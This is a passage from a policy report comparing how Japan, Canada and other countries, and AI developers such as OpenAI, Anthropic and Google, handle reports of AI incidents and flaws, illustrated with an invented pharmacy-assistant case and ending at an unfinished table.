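The appendix specifies who should contact whom, while Action 2 mentions collaboration only in general terms. A provider that discovers a risk the developer may not have noticed should promptly tell the developer and work with it on a response. In one hypothetical case, the provider's contract requires the developer to supply any information the provider needs to answer users' questions. The developer responds quickly, partly because it values users' feedback.

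MIC's first steps for providers after a security breach are to restore an earlier version or switch to a substitute, stop the system, disconnect it from the network, find out what happened and tell the people concerned. A company might also appoint an independent body to investigate the cause. If a system has spread private information, the provider should ask for its deletion and update the algorithm. MIC also wants companies to rehearse their plans, and the company in one of its cases does so at least once a year.

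Most of this practical advice is for providers. In the ministries' table of duties, "handling of vulnerabilities" is an item for providers, while the matching item for developers is "consideration for the latest trends", which is about keeping up with new attack methods. That seems the wrong way round for general-purpose AI. The pharmacy chain can disconnect its prescription records from the assistant, but only the developer can change the model or warn the other pharmacies that use it.

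### One vulnerability on the worksheet

MIC and METI also publish forms that companies can use to check their own work. Their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) explains the intended order. A company first reads the guidelines, then goes through Checklist A, which summarises the main text for all AI businesses. Checklist B covers the Hiroshima principles and is used "as necessary". The company then writes down on a worksheet how it will carry out each item. Before starting, it decides who is responsible, and it sets a date for reviewing the answers. The ministries encourage companies to adapt the forms and drop worksheet items they do not need.

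Suppose a researcher tells the pharmacy chain that a stranger could use the assistant to read other people's prescriptions. The items in the left-hand column below come from the guidelines. The questions and entries are invented to show what a conscientious company might write.

| Item | What the chain asks itself | Possible worksheet entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability: comments from stakeholders | Did the researcher have trouble finding us? | Put a reporting address on the assistant's own page. Responsible: head of customer service |
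| Security: handling of vulnerabilities | Who can confirm the problem and switch the assistant off? | The IT manager may disconnect it from prescription records without asking the board |
| Privacy: response to violations | Has anyone already read someone else's prescription? | Search the logs since launch; the privacy officer contacts the customers affected |
| Hiroshima principle 2: identify and mitigate vulnerabilities | Has the change worked? | Repeat the researcher's test now and after every model update |
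| Hiroshima principles 4 and 12: share information | Does the developer know? | Send the model version, times and examples without names; ask whether other customers have the problem |

The developer would fill in its own forms. Part 3 of the guidelines gives the developer some items that the chain lacks, such as telling providers what caused failures, how repairs are progressing and why there is an update. If both companies did this honestly, the researcher's report would reach everyone who had to act on it.

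The forms are better suited to finding gaps in a company's arrangements than to handling a case. The chain would still need a separate record of when the report arrived, how serious it was and when the leak stopped. Long forms also tend to become a formality. One company in MIC's invented cases deals with this by replacing checklist items that have become routine with newer ones.

### The law and agencies behind the guidelines

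Alongside the guidelines, Japan has a statute, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology (usually called the AI Promotion Act), which came into full effect in September 2025. As enacted, it has no fines and does not require companies to report incidents. The provision most relevant to incidents is Article 16, under which the government analyses cases where improper development or use of AI has violated people's rights, and then gives companies guidance or advice. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. Officials could therefore take up the prescription leak with the companies involved, but someone would first have to tell them about it.

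Article 13 of the Act led to another guideline, which the government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025. According to MIC and METI, it is also meant to encourage voluntary efforts, but by everyone involved with AI.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), provides technical support. It publishes guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming them, or testing them by attacking as an adversary would. It also offers an evaluation tool and studies cases related to AI safety. MIC and METI do not list receiving reports of flaws among AISI's activities.

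IPA does receive such reports for ordinary software. Since 2004 it has worked with JPCERT/CC, a Japanese coordinator similar to CERT/CC, through the Information Security Early Warning Partnership. Someone who finds a weakness reports it to IPA. If the weakness is in a software product, JPCERT/CC contacts the maker and agrees on a publication date with them. If it is in a website, IPA informs the operator.

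This is probably the best route in Japan for a finder whom an AI company ignores, but it would work for only some AI flaws. The prescription leak should qualify if a stranger can exploit it through the pharmacy's website. A weakness in the underlying model is a harder case because the model runs on the developer's servers and is neither a website nor a product that customers install. The wrong dose for a child is not a security weakness, so the finder would have to rely on the company's own enquiry desk. MIC's list of outside contacts that a company should prepare for an incident includes lawyers and other experts but not IPA or JPCERT/CC.

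### The case for soft law, and who checks

MIC and METI give three reasons for choosing guidelines over binding rules. Japan hopes that AI will make up for its shrinking workforce, legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed rules of conduct could hold back innovation. The guidelines' history lends some support to the second reason. The ministries revised them three times in less than two years, and version 1.2 covers AI agents and "physical AI", meaning systems that act on the world through machines such as robots. A statute would have been much slower to change. The third reason is less convincing for the reporting of flaws, since it is hard to see how requiring a company to respond to such reports would hold back innovation.

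The ministries expect pressure from customers and the public to help enforce the guidelines. They warn that a company whose efforts society finds inadequate may lose business. The appendix, where MIC describes how ten companies and the city of Kobe manage AI, contains a little evidence for this. ABEJA, a start-up with about 100 employees, reports that more customers now choose it because of its work on AI ethics.

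The same accounts are the best evidence in the guidelines that companies use them. ABEJA consults the items relevant to its business. The electronics company NEC compares the risks in the guidelines with its own business, builds countermeasures into its development process and writes the necessary ones into manuals and internal rules. Panasonic based the first version of its ethics checklist on METI's earlier governance guidelines, so some of the other evidence is older than it looks. The ministries also chose which companies to feature. ABEJA and NEC describe ethics reviews, committees and staff training, but neither mentions a flaw that an outsider reported.

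The main objection to the guidelines is that nobody checks whether companies follow them. A company fills in its own checklists and does not have to send them to anyone. MIC recommends an evaluation by someone who had no part in designing or running the company's system for managing AI, but that person can be an employee. In one of MIC's examples, a hypothetical small company uses members of its own development team as reviewers and admits that they tend to go easy on their colleagues.

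MIC's one suggestion that would help outsiders is that companies consider publishing how they govern AI and, if they decide against it, publish that decision with their reasons. Anyone could then list the companies that decline to publish and compare their reasons. But companies can ignore this request too, and outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has a good process or none.

The OECD's Reporting Framework is therefore the only part of the arrangement that produces a public result. By March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted answers, including nine Japanese companies. The ministries' expectation applies only to developers of advanced AI that follow the code. The pharmacy chain would not have to show its worksheet to anyone, including the researcher who found the leak.

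## What other countries' guidelines ask for

Canada published a voluntary code a month before the G7 agreed the Hiroshima code. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023), it took effect on 27 September 2023. It is only a few pages long, but it specifies which company collects incident reports and which keeps the records, a question the G7 left open.

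### Canada's division of labour

The code comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. In the current text (ISED, 2023), signatories commit to measures for generative AI systems with general-purpose capabilities. A grid shows which of the eighteen measures apply to developers and which to "managers", the organisations that put a system into operation, control access to it and monitor it. The pharmacy chain would be a manager. A company that trains a model and also runs its own chat assistant is both a developer and a manager. For systems open to the public, sixteen measures apply to developers and six to managers, including four that apply to both.

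Two measures deal with incidents. Managers should monitor the system for harmful uses or impacts, "including through the use of third-party feedback channels", and then inform the developer, restrict the system's use, or both. Developers should "maintain a database of reported incidents" and update the system as needed to keep its safeguards effective. Both measures also apply to systems that the public cannot use.

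ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* uses the example of a system that gives inaccurate health advice to explain when a manager should pass an incident to the developer. The manager monitors for such incidents and may be able to resolve one by adjusting its own safeguards. If the developer might need to act, the manager reports the incident, and the developer tracks it and updates the system. For example, a parent who notices that a pharmacy chain's assistant quotes adult doses for small children would complain to the chain. As the manager, the chain could try giving the assistant a new instruction, and if it needed the developer's help, the complaint should end up in the developer's database.

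This is firmer than Action 2 of the Hiroshima code, but it has the same gap, because "reported" may leave out failures that the developer's own monitoring catches. The code also doesn't ask developers for a feedback channel unless they are managers too. If a developer supplies a model only to other businesses, a researcher who finds a flaw in it would have to write to one of those businesses and hope it passed the message on.

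ISED treats cybersecurity incidents under a separate measure, which asks for a risk assessment and proportionate protection but does not mention outside reports or records. A report of the wrong dose therefore has a clear route to the developer, while a report that a stranger could read other people's prescriptions may not. Piao and colleagues found that company disclosure policies tend to have the opposite gap.

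### What the implementation guide adds

ISED released a managers' guide to the code on 6 March 2025, as the National Law Review reported. Developers' main task after an incident is to maintain the incident database, but the code's web page links to no equivalent guide for them. They therefore get no advice on what an entry should contain, how long to keep it or who may see it.

Managers get much more help from ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*, which lists steps under each measure, though managers only "may consider" them. ISED suggests several feedback channels for both users and "affected parties". The neighbour whose prescription leaked is an affected party, so the chain should give her somewhere to write to. ISED also recommends automatic detection of harmful uses, which would help with failures that nobody complains about.

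ISED advises managers to review incoming reports regularly and to have an incident response team that knows when to escalate a case. Managers should decide in advance who has authority to act, how quickly they expect to respond and when to switch a system off, and they should train staff in all of this. ISED gives no figures, so a chain that set itself six months to respond would technically have followed the advice.

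The advice on records is better than the code's. ISED suggests a central repository that holds incident reports, user feedback, risk assessments, performance figures and changes to the system, with "an appropriate retention period", and recommends version control. If the pharmacy chain did both, it could tell the developer which version of the assistant had given the wrong dose. ISED also advises managers to agree with developers on how to report problems to them, and to share the relevant monitoring data.

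ISED lists "identifying and reporting serious incidents" among the things managers are well placed to do. It doesn't name an authority to receive these reports, so the developer is the only definite recipient.

### Who signed, and what happened to the law

ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) had 14 signatories in November 2023 and now has 46. ISED gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples of the systems the code is for, but OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta are not on the list. Cohere, a Canadian company, is probably the best-known developer of general-purpose models that has signed. Many of the other signatories are banks, telecoms companies, software firms and research institutes. A Canadian company that manages an AI system and follows the code may well have to report incidents to a developer that never promised to keep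 a database of them.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports a Canadian expert's view that the code carries little weight for this reason. The expert also did not expect Canada to adopt economy-wide AI rules.

In 2023, ISED consulted on the code for about six weeks and presented it as a bridge to regulations under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, then before Parliament. The November 2023 version asked firms to apply the measures "in advance of binding regulation" under that Act. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election, as MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains, so the code has no law to replace it. ISED has since removed the phrase from the code, although its FAQ still describes the bill as under consideration.

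### Five other countries

Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India and Australia have all published texts on reporting AI incidents. The table also includes Canada for comparison. The other rows draw on Schwab and colleagues, who read the official texts up to 30 July 2026.

| Country | Text | Who should report, and to whom | Advice or law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Voluntary code (2023) | Managers to developers, who keep a database | Advice, with a commitment from signatories |
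| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) | Notification above a threshold of seriousness, which is still undecided | Advice |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse (2025) | Developers should have reporting procedures, but no event triggers a report | Advice |
| South Korea | AI guidelines for the financial sector (2026) | Financial companies to their supervisor, immediately | Advice |
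| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | A proposed national incident database, with no penalty attached to reporting | Advice |
| India | Guidelines from CERT-In, the national computer emergency team | Notice within six hours, including when attackers use AI to exploit a vulnerability | Guidelines that build on an existing duty |
| India | Rules for online intermediaries (2026) | Online platforms to the authorities, about offences that another law already makes reportable | Law |
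| Australia | National guidance | Developers should have reporting procedures, but no event triggers a report | Advice |

The guidelines differ most in who they ask to act. Of these five countries, only the UK and Australia address developers, and both ask them to have procedures rather than to report anything. A developer could meet either request by writing a procedure and never using it. Schwab and colleagues found that, across their whole sample, only EU law requires developers to report serious incidents.

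South Korea is unusual in that it regulates AI developers. Its AI Framework Act and the decree under it impose binding duties on AI businesses and set a computing-power threshold for the most advanced models, but neither creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The financial supervisor has partly filled this gap for the firms it licenses, through voluntary guidelines that carry no penalty. Under these guidelines, a bank should tell the supervisor at once if a failure of its AI threatens the wider financial system. They are more demanding than other countries' guidelines in one respect, because a bank should report when such an incident "may occur", without waiting for harm. Businesses outside finance, such as pharmacies, have no equivalent body to report to. In summer 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for operators of the most powerful models, which Schwab and colleagues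 think may close some of the gap.

India and the EU have the most reporting provisions of the jurisdictions in the study, with the same number each. None of India's provisions applies to model developers. The six-hour notice covers attacks in which someone uses AI, but not AI systems that fail by themselves, so the pharmacy assistant that confuses two customers would not trigger it. The binding rules apply to online platforms, and a platform that ignores them can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

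India also differs in deliberately leaving out penalties. A committee of its central bank recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure", and the proposed national database takes a similar approach. This is a reasonable start if the aim is to learn how systems fail, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report. It is less effective for the incidents companies most want to hide, because they face no penalty for not reporting them either.

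Singapore's threshold could be the most practical idea in the table, because a small developer cannot notify officials of every wrong answer, and officials could not read that many notices. But until someone defines how serious an incident must be to require a report, each company has to decide for itself. The G7 also leaves that decision to companies.

### Twenty jurisdictions, 105 records

Schwab and colleagues studied how common such provisions are in nineteen countries and territories and the EU. They call these "middle powers" because none of them hosts a developer of the most capable models. Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. For incident reporting, they used the OECD's definition of a serious incident, so they counted a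 provision only if it dealt with actual and severe harm.

They also recorded when a search found nothing, so that readers can tell a country with no rule from one that nobody checked. Experts on each jurisdiction reviewed the findings. Of the 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 describe a required or recommended duty and 78 are confirmed absences, the most of any area.

Six of the 27 are plans for reporting systems that do not operate yet, such as India's database. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report. Only six give a deadline in hours or days, and only three combine a deadline with a consequence. Two of those three are EU law, and the other is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI in the justice system.

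Most of the 78 absences must belong to individual documents. Schwab and colleagues describe each one as a finding about a jurisdiction and an area, but twenty jurisdictions and the three local ones they also examined cannot produce 78 absences in a single area. If so, a government that published a dozen AI documents and dealt with reporting in one of them would add eleven absences to the total, so the ratio of 27 to 78 is a poor guide to how many countries ask for reports. The count by jurisdiction is clearer: ten of the twenty have at least one provision of their own, eight have none, and France and Germany rely on EU law.

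Canada is one of the eight, even though it has a voluntary code. The study left out voluntary codes unless following them helps a company show that it complies with a law already in force. Schwab and colleagues also rule out interim commitments that anticipate future legislation, a description that fits the code Canada published in 2023. The exclusion makes sense in a study of what governments require, but it means the study can record an "absence" where 46 organisations have agreed, under a published code, to pass on incidents or keep a database of them.

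The study's threshold also excludes near misses. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a country with no duty to report near misses from one whose duty fell outside the search. Elsewhere they conclude that no instrument imposes a binding duty to report a near miss. The coding alone can't establish this, though it may well be true.

The way the researchers built the dataset could also have left gaps. They extracted 116 of its 587 records by hand and used a language model to help with the other 471, including 98 from translated texts. A person checked every provision the model proposed against the original, but this catches wrong entries more easily than missing ones, because a provision the model missed might be recorded as absent. The expert reviews should have caught the important cases. The paper is still a draft and has some inconsistencies. For example,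 the analysis counts the Brazilian rule for courts as binding, while the list of sources labels it soft law.

### How 24 countries score

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, is a second comparison and covers 24 countries. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the assessment for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Thirteen of the countries are also in Schwab and colleagues' sample. The others include the United States and China, where companies develop the most capable models.

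The assessment covers 22 topics, one of which is "Risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing mechanisms". For each country, the researchers looked for public evidence on six yes-or-no questions:

- Is there an official channel for reporting AI incidents?
- Does the law require anyone to report them?
- Does reporting cover near misses?
- Are there rules for passing the information on to others who need it?
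- Have officials received and handled particular incidents?
- Have they responded to incidents in public databases?

The answers place each country in one of five tiers. Qiao and colleagues describe countries in the top two as having "relatively stable arrangements". Only about a quarter of the 24 countries reached those tiers for incident reporting, compared with about two-thirds for setting standards and roughly 40% for responding to incidents and learning from them.

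The last two questions improve on a study of documents alone because a country earns credit only by showing that officials have acted. A law alone is not enough, and the evidence of action must date from January 2024 or later.

But one grade covers both incident reporting and near misses, which are quite different achievements, so the figure of one quarter is not an estimate of how many countries collect near misses. Qiao and colleagues also count EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy. A quarter of 24 countries is only six, and if those three are among them, half of the successes come from the same law.

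The standards of evidence also lower some scores. A rule counts only if it addresses or mentions AI, so a country gets no credit for a general duty to report data breaches, even if that duty would cover the prescription leak. Without this restriction, almost any country with a privacy law might have scored well, so it is hard to see a better option. Still, a low score does not mean the leak would go unreported. The researchers also answered "no" where they found no public evidence, which disadvantages governments that publish little or whose websites are hard for foreigners to search.

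Schwab and colleagues counted a single recommendation as a provision, while Qiao and colleagues counted only arrangements that looked stable, so the two studies' headline figures should not be compared. Both studies found that incident reporting lags behind most of the other work they examined.

### Why similar principles lead to different rules

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study belong to the group that supports the Hiroshima process. Endorsing its principles committed them to very little on reporting. Each government had to work out the details itself, and most seem to have started from their existing institutions.

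Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, 113 existed before governments gave them any role in AI. A financial supervisor, for example, can write to the banks it licenses and expect them to comply. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance on AI is formally only advice, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Similarly, an expert in Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Some countries with seemingly lax rules may therefore be stricter in practice.

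The drawback is that existing reporting channels still cover only the kinds of incident they were set up for. Data-protection authorities want to hear about leaks of personal data, financial supervisors about threats to banks, and computer emergency teams about attacks. The leaked prescriptions would probably interest a data-protection authority, but the wrong dose for a child involves no leak, suspicious payment or attack, so it may not be reported to any of them. Governments can adapt these channels. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for instance, now tells companies to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, rather than leaving them to work out whether the usual rules apply.

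Geography probably explains much of the attention to deployers. A government can more easily regulate the bank or pharmacy that uses a model than a developer on another continent, which it cannot license or tax. But geography can't be the whole explanation, because the EU and South Korea placed binding duties on developers anyway, though South Korea's do not include reporting incidents.

Governments also want different things from AI. The Canadian expert attributed Canada's preference for sector-specific rules to its priority on commercialising the technology, and Japan's ministries gave a similar reason for their guidelines. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding bills in the study, but none has passed. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that countries with smaller AI industries are more willing to regulate, but they leave the question open, and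 four unpassed bills would be weak evidence that they are.

Governments that want the same rule may still apply it to different systems. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds could have special duties in the EU but no corresponding ones in South Korea. Of the 101 documents that Schwab and colleagues examined, 59 do not define general-purpose AI or any similar class, so companies have to guess whether they are covered.

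These differences would matter less if somebody combined the reports. Each duty in the study covers a single organisation and what it controls. A developer reports on its model, a bank on its systems and a platform on its service. No country in the sample has assigned a public body to compare reports across models. If assistants from three developers gave the same wrong dose in pharmacies in Toronto, Seoul and Sydney, each chain could follow its national guidelines fully without anyone learning that the cases were connected.

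## Receiving reports from users and outside researchers

If AI systems from different developers give users in Toronto, Seoul and Sydney the same wrong dose, no one can connect the cases until each developer hears about its own. Developers check conversations automatically because no team of people could read them all. Sidhu and colleagues describe how these checks usually work in layers. Fast filters screen requests and answers, slower classifiers examine what the filters flag, and other software periodically reviews stored logs. But some harm leaves no sign in a conversation. If a parent asks about a dose, gets a confident wrong answer and says thank you, the exchange looks like a success. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, come to light only when the people affected report them.

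### How often people notice first

At Microsoft, people reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Monitoring software detected the rest. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that engineers had already dealt with. They identified those about generative AI by the name of the service or by words such as "GPT" in the incident's title, and compared them with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

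The gap probably exists partly because the AI services were new. Almost half of them (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other kinds of service. False alarms were also more common among the monitors' alerts (11.0%) than among human reports (6.6%).

Human reports were harder to handle than automatic alerts. Staff had to reroute 14.3% of human reports to a different team, compared with 9.3% of automatic alerts. Incidents that people reported also took longer to resolve, partly because automatic alerts often include diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide. A good reporting form can supply some of this missing information.

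The 38.3% includes incidents found by Microsoft's own engineers as well as by customers, so it is not the share that outsiders found. It also comes from one company, and the monitors may have improved since early 2024. Most of the incidents were probably ordinary breakdowns. When Chen and colleagues classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand, about half involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned.

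For harmful answers, the share that people notice first is probably higher than 38.3%, since software can detect an unresponsive server much more easily than a wrong dose. Chen and colleagues observe that users were often the ones who reported bad output. But the records contain only failures that people or software detected, so they can't show how many went unreported.

### Twelve systems with different questions

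People who want to report a flaw can send it to many places, each with its own requirements. For the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google), and three belong to security bodies (CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the non-profit MITRE). The others are Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN, three public databases of AI failures, and the OECD's proposed set of questions, which is not yet a form the public can submit.

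The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. From the comparison and the consultations they identified five problems:

- Reporters have trouble finding the channels and learning what will happen to a report.
- It is often unclear which flaws a channel accepts, and organisations sort flaws into incompatible categories.
- Forms differ greatly in what they collect, and often omit details that the recipient needs.
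- Recipients seldom pass reports on, so the reporter has to write to everyone.
- Few channels give any guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

Reporting forms range from seven fields in OpenAI's, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53 in MITRE's. A company's security team might fill in 53 fields after a serious attack, but the customer who saw her neighbour's prescription would give up. Longpre and colleagues found that reporters wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Developers suggested meeting both needs by automatically generating a link to the conversation, so that the user doesn't have to know which model answered her. Recipients also said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, because that affects how urgent it is, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this on their forms.

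Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Anonymity helps people who fear retaliation, such as a pharmacist whose employer wants to keep a leak quiet. But it also prevents the developer from asking follow-up questions or agreeing on a publication date with the reporter. A case number that lets the reporter check back anonymously would solve much of this problem. Nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

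These counts cover 12 prominent systems and leave out the feedback buttons inside chat assistants, which are what most users see. The consultation had a similar bias, with no group for ordinary users. Academics were the largest group, with 14 of the 49 experts, followed by nine people from AI developers. Most of the organisations were North American or European.

### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take reports

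The three developers all separate security flaws from harmful behaviour by a model, though they draw the line in different places.

| Developer | Security flaws | Harmful model behaviour, for researchers | Harmful answers, for ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Bounty on Bugcrowd, or email | Safety bounty for certain kinds of abuse, including some data leaks; private campaigns for some jailbreaks | Thumbs-down button, then "Safety or Legal concern"; web form |
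| Anthropic | Form and bounty on HackerOne | Email for jailbreaks and other safety issues; a form and a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks | Email |
| Google | Bounty for AI vulnerabilities | Feedback inside the product for jailbreaks and similar problems | Rating an answer "Offensive / Unsafe"; "Report a problem"; a separate route for legal complaints |

Developers have good reasons to put more than one team behind these channels. If someone reports that strangers can read other people's accounts, a security engineer needs to see the report quickly, and the company has to keep it confidential. Complaints about bad answers are more numerous and need different expertise. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* also gives reasons for excluding jailbreaks from an earlier bounty programme. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it, so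 the harm to users is hard to assess. If a programme pays only the first reporter of each bug, its staff must also be able to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. These are sensible reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but a developer can still read the reports.

A developer can use one inbox even if several teams handle the reports. With separate inboxes, the reporter has to work out what kind of flaw she has found before she can report it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes the content of prompts and responses, and directs people who find jailbreaks to an email address for user safety. The rules of Anthropic's public bounty, dated May 2026, give a different address for the same kind of report. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes a separate form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. A fourth route pays up to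 $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but researchers must apply to join and sign a secrecy agreement. Anthropic staff may well forward misdirected messages, but these rules don't mention it.

OpenAI has moved partly toward a single intake for reports. In July 2024, its bounty rules directed all reports about models to a separate feedback form. In March 2026, the company opened a second bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Staff may reroute a report between the two programmes (OpenAI, 2026), so a reporter who chooses the wrong one should lose only some time. Neither programme covers jailbreaks, except in private campaigns on particular harms.

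The scope of Google's AI bug bounty programme, launched in October 2025, is the hardest to establish. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, in which an assistant treats hostile text as instructions. But Longpre and colleagues, who checked Google's form in January 2026, found that three of its four categories of prompt attack were in scope and that Google directed only content violations elsewhere. Other people will probably read the rules differently too.

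### What happens to an ordinary user's report

Anthropic commits to acknowledging security researchers' reports within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims to do the same. Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for acknowledging messages to the user-safety address. According to OpenAI's *Report Content*, people who report harmful or illegal content through OpenAI's web form should also get a confirmation, but the company doesn't say when.

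The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested that form in September 2025. Its researchers set up an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and submitted a separate report for each of 20 harmful ChatGPT answers about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks, which came after seven days and did not identify which report it answered.

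The test used only one account and one day's reports, and OpenAI may have treated the 20 reports as a single case. Someone may also have read them without replying, but a child or parent in that position would have had no way to know. An automatic message with a case number would cost almost nothing and would let the reporter add information later or ask what had happened.

Whether someone can report a problem depends partly on having an account. OpenAI lets people report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in (*How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*). Google requires users to sign in to use its "Report a problem" option (*Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*). Neither option would help the neighbour in the pharmacy example, who never used the assistant.

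Language can be another barrier. Anthropic's contact file for security researchers lists English as the preferred language. This is normal in the security profession, but it would be a poor rule for a channel that takes complaints about medical advice in Japanese.

Feedback buttons are the easiest channels to use, but they may send more than the user realises. When someone reports an answer from Gemini in Google's office software, Google adds the prompts, the answer, and any documents and emails that Gemini used as context to the report. An investigator may need all of it, but a person complaining about a privacy leak could send the company more private material. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* warns users that reporting gives the company the right to access their inputs and the outputs to improve its services. A developer could show users what a report will contain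 and let them remove parts before they send it.

Sexual images of children, whether real or AI-generated, need separate treatment because a reporter who follows the usual advice to attach evidence may commit a crime by possessing or submitting them. Of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI comparison, only the AI Incident Database's form gives guidance on this, though Google directs researchers to its route for reporting illegal content. Child-safety organisations told Longpre and colleagues that reporters should send such evidence only to the appropriate authorities, and could send a second report, without the images, identifying the flawed model.

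### One form for several recipients

FLARE-AI is also a working website, on which anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. In the first of the form's eight steps, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the website blocks the report and directs the reporter to the authorities. This protects the reporter, but it is stricter than what the child-safety organisations proposed, and the developer may not learn of the flaw through FLARE-AI.

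The other two answers determine whether the report concerns a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions follow. A reporter who sees no way to misuse the flaw doesn't have to answer questions about attackers. The second step covers contact details, which are optional, and the affected system. After that, the reporter can describe the harm and the flaw, explain how to reproduce it, attach evidence and state any plans to publish. The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory.

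The consultations changed some of the form's questions. Academics pointed out that a chatbot that flatters people may do little harm to any one user but a great deal across society, so the form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and society. Developers wanted to know the reporter's country because their legal duties depend on it. The finished form covers more kinds of information than any of the 12 existing systems, but its designers chose the criteria for that comparison.

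In the eighth step, the reporter downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The website preselects developers, coordinators and databases based on the reporter's answers and produces a file that other organisations' software can read. By default it doesn't store the report, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the website with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. Participants found some terms confusing, had no "unknown" option for details they couldn't supply, and wanted to explain the files they uploaded. The designers fixed these problems. They have not yet measured whether the website leads to more reports or faster repairs, and list both as future work.

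Routing is the most useful but least finished part of FLARE-AI's design. When the website opened on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Reporters had to download the file and send it to other recipients themselves. One direct connection is to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC and a specialist AI team will review reports that arrive this way and, where warranted, contact the affected companies. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports in the format that a particular regulator requires.

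Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, is concerned that a form that makes reporting easy will also attract poor reports (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, WIRED). Chowdhury also thinks credible, authoritative organisations have to support a reporting scheme. A bill that three members of the US Congress introduced in June 2026 would help provide that support by requiring the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill.

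The concern about volume is realistic, because bounty programmes already have this problem. AI tools led to a surge of reports to Google about Android and Chrome, many of little practical value, and Google changed its rewards to favour quality, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Anthropic's bounty rules allow staff to close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical, and require a working demonstration of every vulnerability. A demonstration is reasonable to ask of a security professional who hopes for payment, but not of a parent who reports a wrong dose. Developers therefore need other ways to sort users' reports, such as grouping similar complaints.

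### A report about leaked notes

Suppose a researcher finds that AI assistants from three developers can leak a user's private notes to a stranger. He hurriedly sends all three developers the same message: "Your AI leaks private notes. I've tried several chatbots and most of them do it. Fix this now or I'll post everything."

The message is true, but none of the developers could do much with it. They don't know which product he used, how often it leaked or whether he has seen real people's notes. The threat makes things worse, since Anthropic's policy, for example, requires researchers not to make threats. A usable report to the first developer might contain the following:

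| What the developer needs to know | What the researcher writes |
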